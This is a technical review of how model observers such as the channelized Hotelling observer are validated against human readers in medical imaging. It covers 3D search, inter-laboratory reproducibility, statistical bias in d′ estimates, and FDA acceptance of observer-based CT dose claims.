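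Lago, Abbey and Eckstein (2021), in *Medical Image Quality Metrics for Foveated Model Observers*, point out that most validation studies used one or a few known locations, on the assumption that the results would carry over to search. The Mayo Clinic study let readers page through slices, but each stack was a small volume around the sphere, so they had no large area to search. Its good result for multislice viewing therefore doesn't show how well a model observer predicts readers who must search the whole volume.

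Search times suggest that readers leave much of a 3D image unexamined. In the experiments with noise images, people spent about 3.2 seconds on a single slice and 22.6 seconds on a stack of 100. Their eyes rested for about a quarter of a second at each point in 2D and half a second in 3D, which works out to roughly 13 looks for the single slice and 45 for the entire stack, or less than one look for every two slices. When searching for the small signal, people explored around 80% of a single slice but only around 25% of a stack.

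Eye tracking also distinguished search errors, in which the reader never looks within one degree of the signal, from recognition errors, in which the reader looks at it but still answers "absent". In the stacks, most misses of the small signal were search errors.

Radiologists also leave much of a volume unexamined by central vision. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes two studies of lung nodule searches on CT. Radiologists in one study covered an average of 69% of the lung tissue with central vision, while readers in the other covered only 26.7%, possibly because the investigators defined the central field differently. The tissue covered in the second study still contained about 75% of the nodules. Peripheral vision evidently guides readers to many nodules, but it can't guide them to specks too small for it to detect.

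The undergraduates in the noise experiments had no medical training, and real anatomy is more complicated than filtered noise. According to a news article from UC Santa Barbara, collaborators at the University of Pennsylvania reproduced the effect with some radiologists. The 2020 paper also mentions preliminary results with radiologists and digital breast phantoms, in which small signals became much harder to detect in 3D search. The effect is therefore probably not limited to students, although its size in a clinic could be quite different.

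### How the foveated observer works

The foveated search model is a CHO whose channels become coarser with distance from the point of gaze. At a distance of E degrees, the model divides the frequency of every channel by

1 + 0.7063 E^1.6953.

At the centre of gaze, the finest channel is tuned to 32 cycles per degree. Two degrees away it is tuned to about 10, and five degrees away to about 2.7, or stripes about 0.18 degrees wide. The small signal is narrower than that, so it is hard to detect that far from the centre of gaze, while the large one is several times wider and remains visible.

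The search then proceeds as follows:

1. The model looks at one point in a slice and calculates, for every location, how much more likely the image is with a signal there than without one. It uses the coarser channels for locations further from its gaze.
2. If the evidence somewhere is strong enough, it stops.
3. Otherwise it scrolls to the next slice, unless a location looks suspicious, in which case it moves its gaze there.
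4. For each location in a slice, it multiplies the likelihood ratios from successive looks.
5. It also stops once it has explored a set share of the image. At the end, it takes the strongest evidence found anywhere and compares it with a threshold.

In another version, the model follows a human reader's recorded eye movements and scrolling on the same images. The two versions gave similar results.

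The investigators took the two numbers in the formula, and the amount of internal noise, from a separate experiment in which people stared at a cross while a signal appeared for half a second at a marked place some distance away. The model was not fitted to the readers' success in searching, so its prediction for search is a real test. The comparison with marked locations also used new readers, but in the comparison of 2D and 3D search, the same seven people supplied the data for both fitting and testing. The rule for when to stop also came from how much of the images people had explored, so the model already included part of their search behaviour.

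The standard observers and the foveated model were also tested at different contrasts. The standard observers might have scored close to 100% at the contrasts people saw, so the investigators lowered the contrast until each matched the readers in one condition, then examined its prediction for another. They ran the foveated model only at the readers' contrast because it needs about 80 times as many template calculations as an ordinary scanning observer. This difference probably doesn't explain the main result, since lowering the contrast left room for the standard observers' scores to decline, and none did.

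### Other observers that search

The 2021 paper looks for a cheaper way to include peripheral vision. It calculates a separate d′ for each distance from the point of gaze, then averages them:

average d′ = Σ p(E) d′(E).

Here p(E) is the share of trials in which the reader's closest look falls E degrees from the signal. A made-up example shows how this can produce the pattern in the experiments. Suppose a small signal has a d′ of 3 when someone looks straight at it and 0.5 when they look four degrees away, while a large signal has a d′ of 2 when looked at directly and 1.6 from four degrees away. In a single slice, people look straight at the signal on 90% of trials, and on the rest their closest look is four degrees away. The average d′ is then 2.75 for the small signal and 1.96 for the large one.

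Suppose that in a stack, people look straight at the signal on only 40% of trials, but the extra slices raise every d′ by 25%. The average d′ is now about 1.88 for the small signal and 2.20 for the large one. The same changes in the images and in how people search make one signal harder to detect and the other easier.

Of the weightings the investigators tried, the one based on recorded eye movements best predicted the readers' results, followed by one estimated from search times and image size. Both require people to search some images first, so the method saves computation but doesn't fully replace a reader study.

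Foveated observers can also help with design decisions. Some breast tomosynthesis systems add a synthesized 2D image that summarizes the stack. In *A 2D synthesized image improves the 3D search for foveated visual systems*, Klein, Lago and colleagues found that a foveated model using human eye movements predicted readers' performance for both kinds of signal. The model also reproduced the drop in search errors when readers had the 2D image, which directed their gaze to suspicious regions. A standard observer does not simulate gaze, so it cannot represent this benefit.

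Two other projects extend the approach. Evans, Abbey and colleagues (2024), in *A foveated channelized Hotelling observer model extended to anatomical liver CT images*, moved it from simulated noise to real anatomy. *When to Drill and When to Scan* describes an ideal searcher with human-like peripheral vision, designed to find the best way to go through a stack of slices. The searcher can "drill", holding its gaze still while scrolling, or "scan" across each slice before moving on. Its performance is an upper limit for anyone with human vision, and is lower than the limit set by the image data alone.

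Another family of search observers doesn't model the retina. The observer in Lin and Gifford (2026), *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, first picks out suspicious locations and then judges each more carefully. It can also ignore any image feature whose value is below a threshold, on the theory that people attend only to what stands out. Four students and faculty members searched simulated nuclear images, with 72 test images for each of four aperture sizes. They did best with an aperture about as wide as the lesion, because a smaller one left the image noisy and a larger one blurred it.

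A version without thresholds predicted the readers' average well for the three smallest apertures. An earlier version, which used the same features to find and judge locations, had not predicted people accurately. Adding thresholds cut the training images needed for stable results from about 600 to 200, which matters if the images have to come from patients. But four averages are a weak test of a model when the investigators can also choose its features, thresholds and stages. A test on a new kind of image would be more convincing.

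### Transfer to new images

Researchers in cardiac SPECT, a nuclear scan that shows blood flow in the heart muscle, have tested model observers by fitting them to human scores on one set of images, then using them to predict human scores on another. If a model observer's accuracy drops sharply on the second set, the fit probably captured something specific to the first.

One group built observers that learn directly from readers' scores. The first used a support vector machine, which learns from examples how combinations of channel outputs relate to scores. Kalayeh, Marin and colleagues (2011) report in *Channelized relevance vector machine as a numerical observer for cardiac perfusion defect* that it had predicted scores better and more robustly than the classical CHO. Their newer observer used a relevance vector machine, which typically bases its predictions on far fewer examples. It was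 about as accurate on new images but much simpler and faster to run.

A learned observer is more flexible than a CHO, so it would normally be more likely to overfit its training data. It still predicted readers better, which suggests that the CHO did worse here because it was too rigid. Adjusting a CHO's internal noise cannot make it respond to a feature that its template ignores. However, the result comes from the group that developed the learned observers, and the advantage may depend on how different the new images are. Networks trained on readers' ratings of artificial liver lesions also predicted readers better than a CHO on new reconstruction software, but only when each network handled a single lesion size.

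Investigators can test a model observer on images with new samples of noise from the same scanner and software, or on images from software that the observer's designers have never used. Engineers usually want to evaluate new software, so the second test is the relevant one. To run it, investigators can fit the observer without any images from one type of software, predict the readers' scores for that type, and repeat this for each type.

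### Inherited validation

Most studies that use a model observer cite earlier work in which it agreed with readers, rather than validating it again. This is often reasonable, since repeating a reader study each time would defeat the purpose of using one, but the earlier work provides weaker support as the new images become less like the ones it tested.

Some studies rely on earlier work done under similar conditions. Viry and colleagues took their CHO from an earlier study of the same phantom, so the main changes were the scanners and their settings. Racine and colleagues used a simple task and relied on earlier evidence that ten channels are enough to imitate people on such tasks.

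*CTLESS* used deep learning to correct nuclear heart scans for radiation absorbed by the body, without the CT scan that this correction usually requires. It evaluated the result with a channelized Hotelling observer because earlier studies had found that this observer could emulate people on the same task with similar defects. Those findings carry over well for the location and type of defect, but the processing was new, and processing can affect people and model observers differently. In the accelerated MRI study, for instance, an AI reconstruction helped readers much more than it helped the model observer.

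*Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* used a CHO with Laguerre-Gauss channels to compare a three-dimensional technique with a two-dimensional one. To justify this choice, the investigators cite evidence that the observer follows human trends for roughly round targets in backgrounds without strong directional texture. They adapted the observer for calcifications, which have irregular shapes, and ran 30 "computational readers", each trained on a different set of images. These readers vary because their training images differ, so their variation does not measure how much radiologists differ.

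More importantly, the observer always knew where the lesion would be. The trial could therefore measure how much evidence each technique provides about a calcification at a known location, but not whether a radiologist scrolling through the slices would find it. Standard observers have mispredicted human performance for just such small signals in stacks.

A large amount of data can make a validation inherited from earlier work look stronger than it is. In 2025, *Predicting the quality of digital mammography from the perspective of detectability* applied a CHO, tuned to match human results on clusters of microcalcifications, to about 3.7 million image regions. Using so many regions makes the observer's average score very precise, but it doesn't add evidence that a person would get the same score.

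Sometimes the earlier check was small. In *Optimization of hypovascular liver lesion detectability in dual-energy CT*, Gulizia, Dromain and colleagues (2026) used an NPWE observer to test whether a new kind of CT image would allow hospitals to inject less iodine, the contrast agent that brightens the liver and makes lesions easier to see. Their evidence that the observer matched people was a preliminary comparison with two human observers, for which they reported a very good correlation. From the model observer's d′, they estimated that iodine could potentially be reduced by at least 31.3%.

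A correlation cannot support such a figure, even with many more readers, because it does not show whether the readers' d′ improves as much as the observer's. Their observer also used the frequency calculation, which Poludniowski and colleagues found exaggerated the benefit of noise suppression on a modern scanner.

There is also a problem with the arithmetic. The 31.3% is the relative increase in d′ over the standard images. If d′ is proportional to the amount of iodine, as the investigators assume, then keeping the standard d′ would require 1/1.313, or 76%, of the usual iodine, a reduction of about 24%. If d′ rose only half as much for people as for the model observer, the reduction would be about 14%. Gulizia and colleagues do call the result theoretical and say it needs confirmation in patients.

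### When error bars overlap

A study can also run its own validation and learn very little from it. *Objective comparison of lesion detectability in low and medium-energy collimator iodine-123 mIBG* (Gregory, Murray and colleagues, 2016) compared two types of collimator for scans used to find certain tumours of the nervous and hormonal systems. A collimator is a metal grid in front of the detector that blocks radiation arriving at the wrong angle. The thin-walled type gave sharper images but let through some high-energy radiation, which added background. The thicker-walled type gave blurrier images with less background.

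Two physicists and two radiologists, all with more than ten years' experience, scored 100 phantom images for each of two collimators. The investigators adjusted the CHO's lowest frequency until its AUCs were as close as possible to the readers' averages on the same images. The results were:

| Collimator | Readers | CHO |
|---|---|---|
| Thick walls | 0.89 ± 0.11 | 0.93 ± 0.12 |
| Thin walls | 0.92 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.12 |

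Gregory and colleagues concluded that they had validated the observer because these values lie within one another's standard errors. But with errors this large, an observer with an AUC of 0.78 on the thick-walled collimator would also have been within 0.11 of the readers' AUC.

In these results, the readers' average is higher for the thin-walled collimator, while the CHO's is higher for the thick-walled one. The paper's discussion assigns the readers' two figures to the opposite collimators, which would make the order agree. Neither difference is large enough to settle which collimator is better. The investigators then ran the CHO on 400 images for each of eight collimators and found average AUCs of 0.933 for the thick-walled type and 0.891 for the sharper, thin-walled type. This difference of 0.042 is statistically significant for the CHO but much smaller than the gap between the CHO and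 readers that would still have passed the validation.

The readers' scores in this study add little support for the recommendation to use thick walls. The recommendation may well be right, because other groups had reached it by looking at images and there is a good physical reason for it.

### When a rough check is enough

*CTLESS* defends using model observers on limited evidence. Early in development, they are a practical way to identify promising methods, which investigators can then test with readers. On this view, an observer only needs to rank the methods roughly correctly.

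The closer the candidates are, the more precise the check must be. Suppose the observer's estimate of the difference between two protocols has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03 in AUC. If the true difference for readers is 0.10, the observer will choose the wrong protocol less than once in a thousand comparisons. If the true difference is 0.02, it will choose the wrong one about a quarter of the time. The same observer can be adequate for discarding a very poor protocol but nearly useless for choosing between two good ones.

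This calculation covers only random errors. In 3D search, the standard observers all erred in the same direction on the small signal, so running more of them or using more images would have made the wrong answer look more certain. Later reader studies do not correct every mistake either. Readers will probably expose the error if the observer wrongly favours a method, but they may never see a method it wrongly rejects. Investigators could guard against this by including a few rejected methods in the reader study.

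## Do different laboratories get the same answer from the same images?

Researchers who rely on an earlier validation assume that their software computes the same observer that the earlier investigators tested against human readers. Two groups have checked this assumption by sending the same images to several laboratories and comparing the resulting scores.

### One observer in thirteen laboratories

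*Inter-laboratory comparison of Channelized Hotelling Observer computation* (Ba, Abbey and colleagues, 2018) describes an exercise with 13 laboratories in six countries. The organizers scanned a plain water tank on a hospital CT scanner and cut the slices into squares of 200 by 200 pixels. They inserted a faint disc into half of the squares. The disc was 6, 8 or 10 mm wide and shaded like a liver lesion. For each disc size, every laboratory received 200 images with the disc and 200 without, all labeled.

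The organizers specified the CHO exactly, down to the width and spacing of its ten difference-of-Gaussians channels. They let each laboratory decide how to divide the images between training and testing, and how to estimate its uncertainty.

The laboratories' d′ values differed by less than 5% for the 6 mm disc, 16% for the 8 mm disc and 18% for the 10 mm disc. When the laboratories ran the observer on 400 unlabeled images at half the dose, the values differed by less than 21%. Nobody knows the true d′ for real scans, so these figures measure agreement, not accuracy.

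This was an easy test, because every disc had a d′ above 4. That corresponds to an AUC above 0.997, so the laboratories would have looked identical on the AUC scale. Ba and colleagues expect more disagreement with textured backgrounds, unknown locations or fewer images.

The laboratories could also correct their results after seeing everyone else's, and three did. One had defined the channels in the wrong mathematical domain, and another had cropped the images to 64 by 64 pixels. A third had a coding error that stretched the grey levels of every image to the same range before the observer it had chosen itself scored them. A fourth laboratory had a covariance matrix unlike the others' and a lower d′, and nobody found a scaling factor that explained the difference. A laboratory working alone would have had no reason to suspect any of these problems.

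### Too few images

Eight laboratories used resubstitution, which trains and tests the observer on the same images and overstates performance. Four used the hold-out method, which tests on separate images. Hold-out results understate what the observer could do with unlimited training, because chance features that a template picks up from its training images add error on new ones.

If the channel outputs follow normal distributions with the same covariance in both classes, statistical theory gives the average size of the overstatement. With p channels and n images in each class, resubstitution produces

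average estimated d′² = [(2n − 2)/(2n − p − 3)] × (d′² + 2p/n).

The term 2p/n arises because the average images of the two classes differ a little by chance, even when neither contains a lesion. The fraction in front of it is larger than 1 because a covariance matrix estimated from few images makes some combinations of channels look less noisy than they are.

Suppose the true d′ is 2 and the observer has ten channels. With 50 images per class, resubstitution gives about 2.2, and hold-out gives about 1.8 by a standard approximation. With 200 images per class, the two results are about 2.05 and 1.95. A laboratory that used resubstitution with 50 images per class from one scanner and 200 from another would therefore tend to prefer the scanner with fewer images, even if the two were equally good. More channels increase the overestimate. With 40 channels and 50 images per class, resubstitution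 would give about 3.1 instead of 2.

One of the participating laboratories, at the FDA, measured both biases on the 10 mm disc. As the number of training images grew, the resubstitution estimate fell and the hold-out estimate rose, until they met at roughly 200 images. This helps to explain why the 13 laboratories agreed so well despite their different methods. With only 50 images, according to Ba and colleagues, the two methods would have given significantly different answers. Both estimates change almost linearly with 1/n, where n is the number of training images, so an investigator can extend either line to 1/n = 0 to estimate d′ for unlimited training.

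*Task-Based Optimization of Computed Tomography Imaging Systems* (2015) found the same two biases in estimates of the Hotelling observer's performance. Related estimates in that work had error bars from the jackknife, which recalculates a result with some images left out. The error bars showed random variation but not the bias, which was visible only in comparison with a direct calculation of the right answer.

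### Tenfold disagreement about uncertainty

The 13 laboratories agreed far less about how precise their estimates were. The largest stated uncertainty was about ten times the smallest, for the same observer and the same images.

Suppose a hospital measures a d′ of 5.0 on one scanner and 5.4 on another. If each value has a standard error of 0.05, the difference is nearly six times its own standard error, and the hospital can be confident that the scanners differ. If each has a standard error of 0.5, the difference is only about half its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

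Most laboratories used the bootstrap, which makes many data sets by drawing images at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and then measures how much d′ varies among them. Some kept the template fixed and redrew only the test images, which shows how much that template's score depends on which images it is tested on. Others also redrew the training images, which shows how much the result would vary if someone repeated the whole study. Both calculations are legitimate, but a reader who sees only "± 0.2" cannot tell which one a laboratory used. The published abstract (2018) concludes that there is no agreement on how to estimate this variance.

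Two laboratories instead used exact confidence intervals, and their results were consistent even though one wrote its own code and the other used a public program. This method also assumes that channel outputs are normally distributed. Under that assumption, theory gives the whole distribution of the resubstitution result for any true d′, not just its average. The 95% interval contains every true d′ for which the observed result would fall in the middle 95% of that distribution.

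An exact interval therefore accounts for both the overstatement and the random error, so the laboratory can use all its images without holding any back. The interval applies to an observer with unlimited training, whereas a hold-out result applies to one trained on the images at hand. It is exact only as far as the assumption holds, and a coding error can still make it wrong.

### Each laboratory's most human-like observer

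Ba and colleagues also invited the laboratories to run whichever observer they thought would best predict human performance, using the half-dose images with the 8 mm disc. Seven laboratories did so, and their d′ values differed by more than a factor of two. All were significantly higher than the d′ of three people who had judged the same images.

Nearly all of these observers were CHOs, but their channels and adjustments to human data differed. Some laboratories added internal noise, others rescaled the scores or retuned the channels, and two made no adjustment. Several justified their choice by citing its earlier agreement with people on mammograms, breast tomosynthesis or artificial lumpy backgrounds. That agreement evidently did not extend to the level of human performance on a uniform CT image, even though a uniform background is about the simplest there is.

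Human performance is itself hard to establish. Six laboratories tested a total of 22 people, none of them radiologists, on the labeled images. For the 10 mm disc, human d′ ranged from 1.7 at one laboratory to 4.2 at another, a factor of 2.5, while that of the specified CHO varied by a factor of only 1.2 on the same images.

Part of this range comes from converting percentages to d′. Readers were right 89% to nearly 100% of the time, and close to 100% a few mistakes change d′ a great deal. In a 2AFC test of 200 trials, one mistake gives a d′ of about 3.6 and three give about 3.1. The display mattered too, as one laboratory adjusted the brightness and contrast of its images to make the discs stand out, and its readers had the highest d′ for all three sizes. Two laboratories tested only one person each, so their results may mostly reflect who that person was.

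This weakens the comparison with the seven human-like observers a little, because three readers from a different laboratory might have set the reference higher. It also suggests one reason those observers disagreed, since an observer tuned to match a laboratory's own readers will reflect their skill and display settings. Ba and colleagues suggest comparing ratios between the observer and people instead, such as how much harder the 6 mm disc is than the 8 mm disc.

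### Seven laboratories and their eye filters

Monnin, Racine and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of image quality and detectability in computed tomography*, gave laboratories much more freedom. They sent the same CT scans of a phantom to seven laboratories in four countries. The scans were taken at doses of 1.5, 5 and 15 mGy (milligray, a unit of radiation dose) and came in standard and high-resolution versions. Each laboratory measured the blur at the edge of a plastic rod and the noise in a uniform region, then calculated the NPW observer's d′ from spatial frequencies. The target was a 10 mm disc in the standard images and a 2 mm disc in the high-resolution ones.

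At 15 mGy, the highest result for the 10 mm disc was 49% above the lowest, a spread equal to 39% of the midpoint between them. For the 2 mm disc, the spread was 17% of the midpoint.

The laboratories measured the noise in different places. CT noise is usually strongest at the centre of a phantom, where the fewest X-rays get through. The two laboratories that measured it near the edge reported the two highest d′ values for the 10 mm disc. Another laboratory did not remove the gradual change in brightness between the centre and the edge, so that change counted as noise, and the laboratory's d′ was the lowest. The laboratories also processed the rod's edge differently, and the study could not separate the effects of blur and noise. Even two laboratories that ran the same program, with different options, measured noticeably different blur.

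The laboratories then added an eye filter, which turns the NPW observer into the NPWE observer. Each laboratory chose its own filter, viewing distance and display magnification. The highest d′ was now 6.45 times the lowest for the 10 mm disc and 5.15 times for the 2 mm disc.

Magnification, like viewing distance, changes how the eye filter treats a lesion. A 10 mm disc shown at its real size spans about 1.1 degrees of the visual field when viewed from half a metre. At threefold magnification it spans about 3.4 degrees, and the filter gives less weight to this coarser pattern. The two laboratories with the lowest d′ for this disc had both assumed threefold magnification.

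The highest value may come from mixed-up units. Two laboratories listed the same filter constant, 6.44, but one gave it per degree and the other per millimetre. Using the constant per degree puts the filter's peak at about 0.6 cycles per degree, while all the other filters peaked near 4, as human vision does. Monnin and colleagues note the unusual peak but do not attribute it to the units. Even without that laboratory, the highest d′ for the 10 mm disc would be more than four times the lowest.

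All seven filters came from studies that had found good agreement with human readers. Their results can still differ this much because a correlation with readers does not depend on the absolute size of d′. Monnin and colleagues collected no reader data, so their study cannot show which laboratory's results, if any, were closest to those of human readers.

### What carries over between laboratories

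A d′ from one laboratory is a poor target for another. For a lesion with a contrast of 10 Hounsfield units (the brightness scale of CT), the lowest NPWE result gives a d′ of about 1.6 and an AUC of 0.86, and the highest gives a d′ of 10, at which no lesion would be missed. In these images, d′ rose roughly with the square root of the dose, so to reach the same d′, the laboratory with the lowest NPW result would need about 2.2 times the dose of the laboratory with the highest. With the eye filters (NPWE), the factor would in theory be about 40.

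The laboratories agreed much better about the effect of changing the dose. When the dose fell from 15 to 5 mGy, the NPW observer's d′ for the 10 mm disc fell to between 54% and 62% of its original value, depending on the laboratory. Across both discs and both lower doses, the laboratories' results differed by at most 8.2 percentage points. With eye filters, the published values differ by up to about 13 points (the paper's text gives 9.5%), which is still small compared with a sixfold disagreement.

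Lowering the dose mostly strengthens the noise without changing its texture or the blur. A laboratory's choice of filter or measuring region therefore multiplies d′ by nearly the same factor at every dose, and the factor cancels when the laboratory divides its d′ at one dose by its d′ at another. If noise power is inversely proportional to dose, d′ for any NPW or NPWE observer should fall to √(5/15), or 58%, of its value at the higher dose, a figure in the middle of the range the laboratories found.

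The factor may not cancel when the comparison changes the blur, the noise texture or the lesion. With eye filters, the d′ for the 10 mm disc in the standard images was 3.9 times that for the 2 mm disc in the high-resolution images at one laboratory, and 14.7 times at another. An engineer can therefore put some trust in another laboratory's estimate of how much a lower dose reduces detectability, but much less in its comparison of two kinds of reconstruction software.

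### What to write down

The name of an observer does not identify it. *Institutional CT dose reduction*, a study of CT doses from 2015 to 2024, used a CHO with four Gabor channels, which respond to stripes of a certain width and direction. The CHO in the comparison of 13 laboratories had ten channels, all of them blind to direction. To reproduce a score, another laboratory would need at least the following:

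| Part of the study | What to record |
|---|---|
| Images | Dose, reconstruction software, pixel size, number of images per class, and the size and position of each measured region |
| Lesion | Size, contrast and profile, and whether the investigators inserted it or estimated it from images |
| Observer | Every channel or filter setting with its unit, the viewing distance and the magnification |
| Training and testing | Which images served for each, and which classes went into the covariance matrix |
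| Internal noise | The amount, where it enters the calculation, and the reader data behind it |
| Uncertainty | The method, and whether it redraws training images, test images or both |
| Readers | Their number and experience, the number of trials, and the display settings |

Laboratories can still make mistakes when following a written description, as the wrongly cropped images showed. Ba and colleagues made their images and scores freely available, so a newcomer can run the specified CHO on the images and compare the result with those of the 13 laboratories before applying it to anything new.

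For an AI evaluator, the corresponding record is the exact model version, the full prompt, the sampling settings (which control how random the answers are), the rating scale and the rule for combining verdicts into a score. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that switching models changed the leniency of verdicts by up to 56.1 percentage points. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), agreement with people depended on the scale but hardly on the randomness setting. The combined score can also hide changes. When Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, told a judge model to put accuracy first, the share of prompts with changed outcomes was 6.7 percentage points higher than in reruns with the original instructions, but the overall score barely moved.

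## When do regulators accept a model observer in place of readers?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts model-observer results as part of the evidence for claims about CT image quality and dose. It decides case by case how much weight to give them, and it has not ruled that a model observer can replace readers in general. Most new scanners and imaging software reach the US market through clearance, in which the FDA compares a device with one already on sale. Class III devices, the highest risk category, usually need approval, which requires more evidence.

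### A model observer for CT dose claims

The FDA added a channelized Hotelling observer (CHO) for CT to its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* on 24 September 2023, and still listed it in August 2026. A developer scans a uniform, water-like phantom containing four faint discs between 3 and 10 mm across. The CHO is given each disc's location and measures how detectable the disc is. The developer can compare new software with old at the same dose, or find the lower dose at which the new software matches the old.

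The second comparison converts a gain in d′ into a percentage reduction in dose. Suppose d′ rises with the square root of dose, which is only roughly true of modern software. If the new software raises the observer's d′ by 41%, its images can match the old ones at half the dose, because 1/1.41² is about 0.5. If readers' d′ rises by only 15%, the dose can fall by only about 24%. A moderate error in estimating the readers' gain therefore leads to a large error in the dose reduction.

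The FDA tested the tool's code on images from the comparison of 13 laboratories, which showed that the code computes the intended observer. It also cites a simulated breast-imaging trial that used the same observer and whose results matched those of a trial with radiologists, but that kind of scan differs from CT. Neither the test nor the simulated trial compares the observer with people reading CT images, although the FDA has cited a published study that does.

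The catalogue justifies channels partly by their resemblance to human vision, but the tool defaults to Laguerre-Gauss channels, which Barrett and colleagues advise against for modelling human observers. The FDA reports that the tool's other channel sets give very similar results for round discs on a uniform background, so the choice may matter little on this phantom, though it could matter more in liver images.

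The FDA warns that the phantom has no anatomy and does not represent different body sizes. A dose reduction measured with it "does not transfer directly to clinical tasks on specific patients." The FDA has not evaluated any tool in the catalogue for a specific context of use (the question the tool helps to answer and its role in answering it). The manufacturer has to show that the tool suits its purpose.

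### What manufacturers submit

Manufacturers have combined phantom measurements with different amounts of human review. Innolitics, a consultancy that keeps a database of FDA clearances, reports that a model observer supported the claim that reconstruction software called FIRST 2.0 maintained low-contrast detectability at a reduced dose, and that one radiologist reviewed the diagnostic quality of the images. For a GE deep-learning method cleared in September 2021, nine radiologists evaluated 60 clinical cases, according to Innolitics' *K212067 · Ge Healthcare Japan Corporation*.

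Innolitics' *K254120 · Subtle Medical, Inc* describes a neural-network denoiser that the FDA cleared on 15 May 2026. The manufacturer reported a higher d′ on phantoms than with conventional reconstruction, and radiologists rated 270 clinical cases for diagnostic usefulness and artefacts. Such ratings can reveal obvious image damage, but they do not measure how many lesions radiologists would find.

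The FDA does not always prefer human evidence. Many manufacturers claim that their CT devices reduce the streaks caused by metal implants, and most studies of these claims have asked people to rate the images. Vaishnav, Ghammraoui and colleagues (2020) explain in *CT metal artifact reduction algorithms* that the FDA considers such ratings unlikely to be enough for specific claims, especially quantitative ones. Software might remove streaks far from an implant and make the image look better, yet hide a lesion beside the metal. The researchers, from the FDA and the scanner manufacturer Canon, used a CHO to measure detection on a simulated head containing metal. They found that reducing streaks does not always improve an image for a given task.

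Software that helps a radiologist find or diagnose disease is tested differently, because a model observer cannot show how the radiologist will respond to the software's suggestions. Innolitics notes that an AI diagnostic aid would typically need a comparative reader study. The FDA's current framework for detection aids, issued on 28 September 2022, consists of *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) and a companion guidance on clinical performance, which Innolitics' *2022 FDA Guidance* (2022) describes as applying to AI software that assists in detecting disease.

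On 1 April 2026 the FDA refused a petition to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from review before sale. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the petition argued that radiologists would readily notice harmful changes in the software. The FDA answered that the true diagnosis may not be available before the software contributes to a mistake. It also rejected the idea that success with one device shows that a manufacturer's methods will suit the next. Over several years, it had put every application for one type of device on hold, partly because of problems with performance tests or their results, even though many of the manufacturers already had an earlier device on the market.

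### The dispute over dose percentages

In August 2025 Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports government whistleblowers, asked the FDA to remove the CT tool from its catalogue. PEER was acting partly on behalf of Xin He, an FDA scientist. Its *Demand for Correction under the Information Quality Act* (2025) contrasts dose reductions of 50% to 82% on cleared devices with safe reductions of less than 25% in five studies that used human observers.

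PEER also describes a hospital's 2018 report that a scanner's default setting had cut the dose by up to 75% without the staff realizing it, and that one patient's abnormality went undetected.

This evidence is serious but incomplete. The five studies came from a search that He made after the hospital's report, and PEER itself says that the FDA never carried out the systematic review he requested. The catalogue entry dates from 2023, so it cannot have caused the 2018 case, although manufacturers were already using CHOs to support dose claims. We also can't tell from one missed abnormality whether the radiologist would have found it at full dose.

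The FDA (2026) refused the request on 4 May. It called model observers scientifically valid and noted that researchers had used them for more than two decades. It also wrote that the CT tool is voluntary, that developers must judge whether it suits their purpose, and that the tool alone cannot support claims about particular patients or diseases. PEER takes the FDA's silence about the dose figures as agreement, but the FDA had declined to address most of the complaint's requests because it considered them outside the procedure.

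The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone can prove a tool wrong. The FDA argued that falsifiability applies to hypotheses, not methods. PEER's *Request for Reconsideration of Agency Response to Demand for Correction* (2026), filed on 2 June, replies that a thermometer is useful only because people have tested whether it measures temperature accurately. PEER is right about this, but it goes too far in calling the CHO pseudoscience. Investigators have compared CHOs with readers many times, and the standard versions clearly failed when readers had to search a stack of slices.

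The more useful question in PEER is what a dose percentage on a label should predict. If it predicts only the detection of discs in a phantom, a hospital has little basis for using it to set a patient's dose. Philips tested one of its dose claims with human observers on a phantom, and it attaches a warning to that claim telling hospitals to consult a radiologist and a physicist about the dose for each clinical task. If the percentage is meant to predict how well radiologists perform on patients, the manufacturer needs evidence from tasks much closer to clinical reading.

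### More influence requires more evidence

The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* offers a method for deciding how much evidence a model needs. The FDA issued this guidance in November 2023 and still listed it as final in April 2026. It builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. "V&V" stands for verification (checking that the software correctly solves the model's equations) and validation (checking the model against the real world).

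An FDA webinar of the same title (2024) goes through the nine steps:

1. State the question the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the model's risk.
4. Choose the kinds of evidence to collect.
5. Set a goal for each, such as how many samples to test.
6. Explain why the plan should be sufficient, and preferably discuss it with the FDA.
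7. Carry out the plan.
8. Judge whether the results support the intended use.
9. Write a report.

Risk in the third step has two parts. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong answer could do and how likely that harm is. Consequence depends on the question, so an accurate model does not reduce it. The guidance has no formula for converting risk into a required number of readers or images, and the developer has to justify the numbers chosen.

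The guidance covers models based on physics or other first principles and excludes stand-alone statistical and machine-learning models. A CHO estimates its template from sample images, so it does not fit neatly within that scope. For mixed models, FDA officials recommended separating the physics from the data-driven parts where possible and using other FDA resources to assess those parts. According to DiMe, a digital medicine society, a seven-step FDA framework applies the same reasoning to AI models in drug submissions, grading them by influence and consequence.

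In a low-risk case, a developer might claim that new CT software makes a 5 mm disc easier to detect at the usual dose. A channelized Hotelling observer supports the claim, but radiologists also check clinical images separately, so the model is only one source of evidence. A wrong answer would probably do little harm because the dose is unchanged and hospitals can still view the conventional reconstruction. Reasonable evidence for the model observer would include a check of its code against published results, repeated phantom scans, and an earlier study in which the same observer matched readers on similar discs.

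Now suppose the developer wants to make a quarter of the normal dose the default for patients with suspected liver cancer, and the CHO is the only evidence. Its influence is as high as possible, and a wrong prediction could cause readers to miss tumours. Say readers have a d′ of 2 at full dose, which would fall to about 1 at a quarter of the dose with the old software. The CHO predicts that the new software will restore it to 2, but readers reach only 1.5. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, they will find about 44% of the lesions instead of the 64% they would find at full dose.

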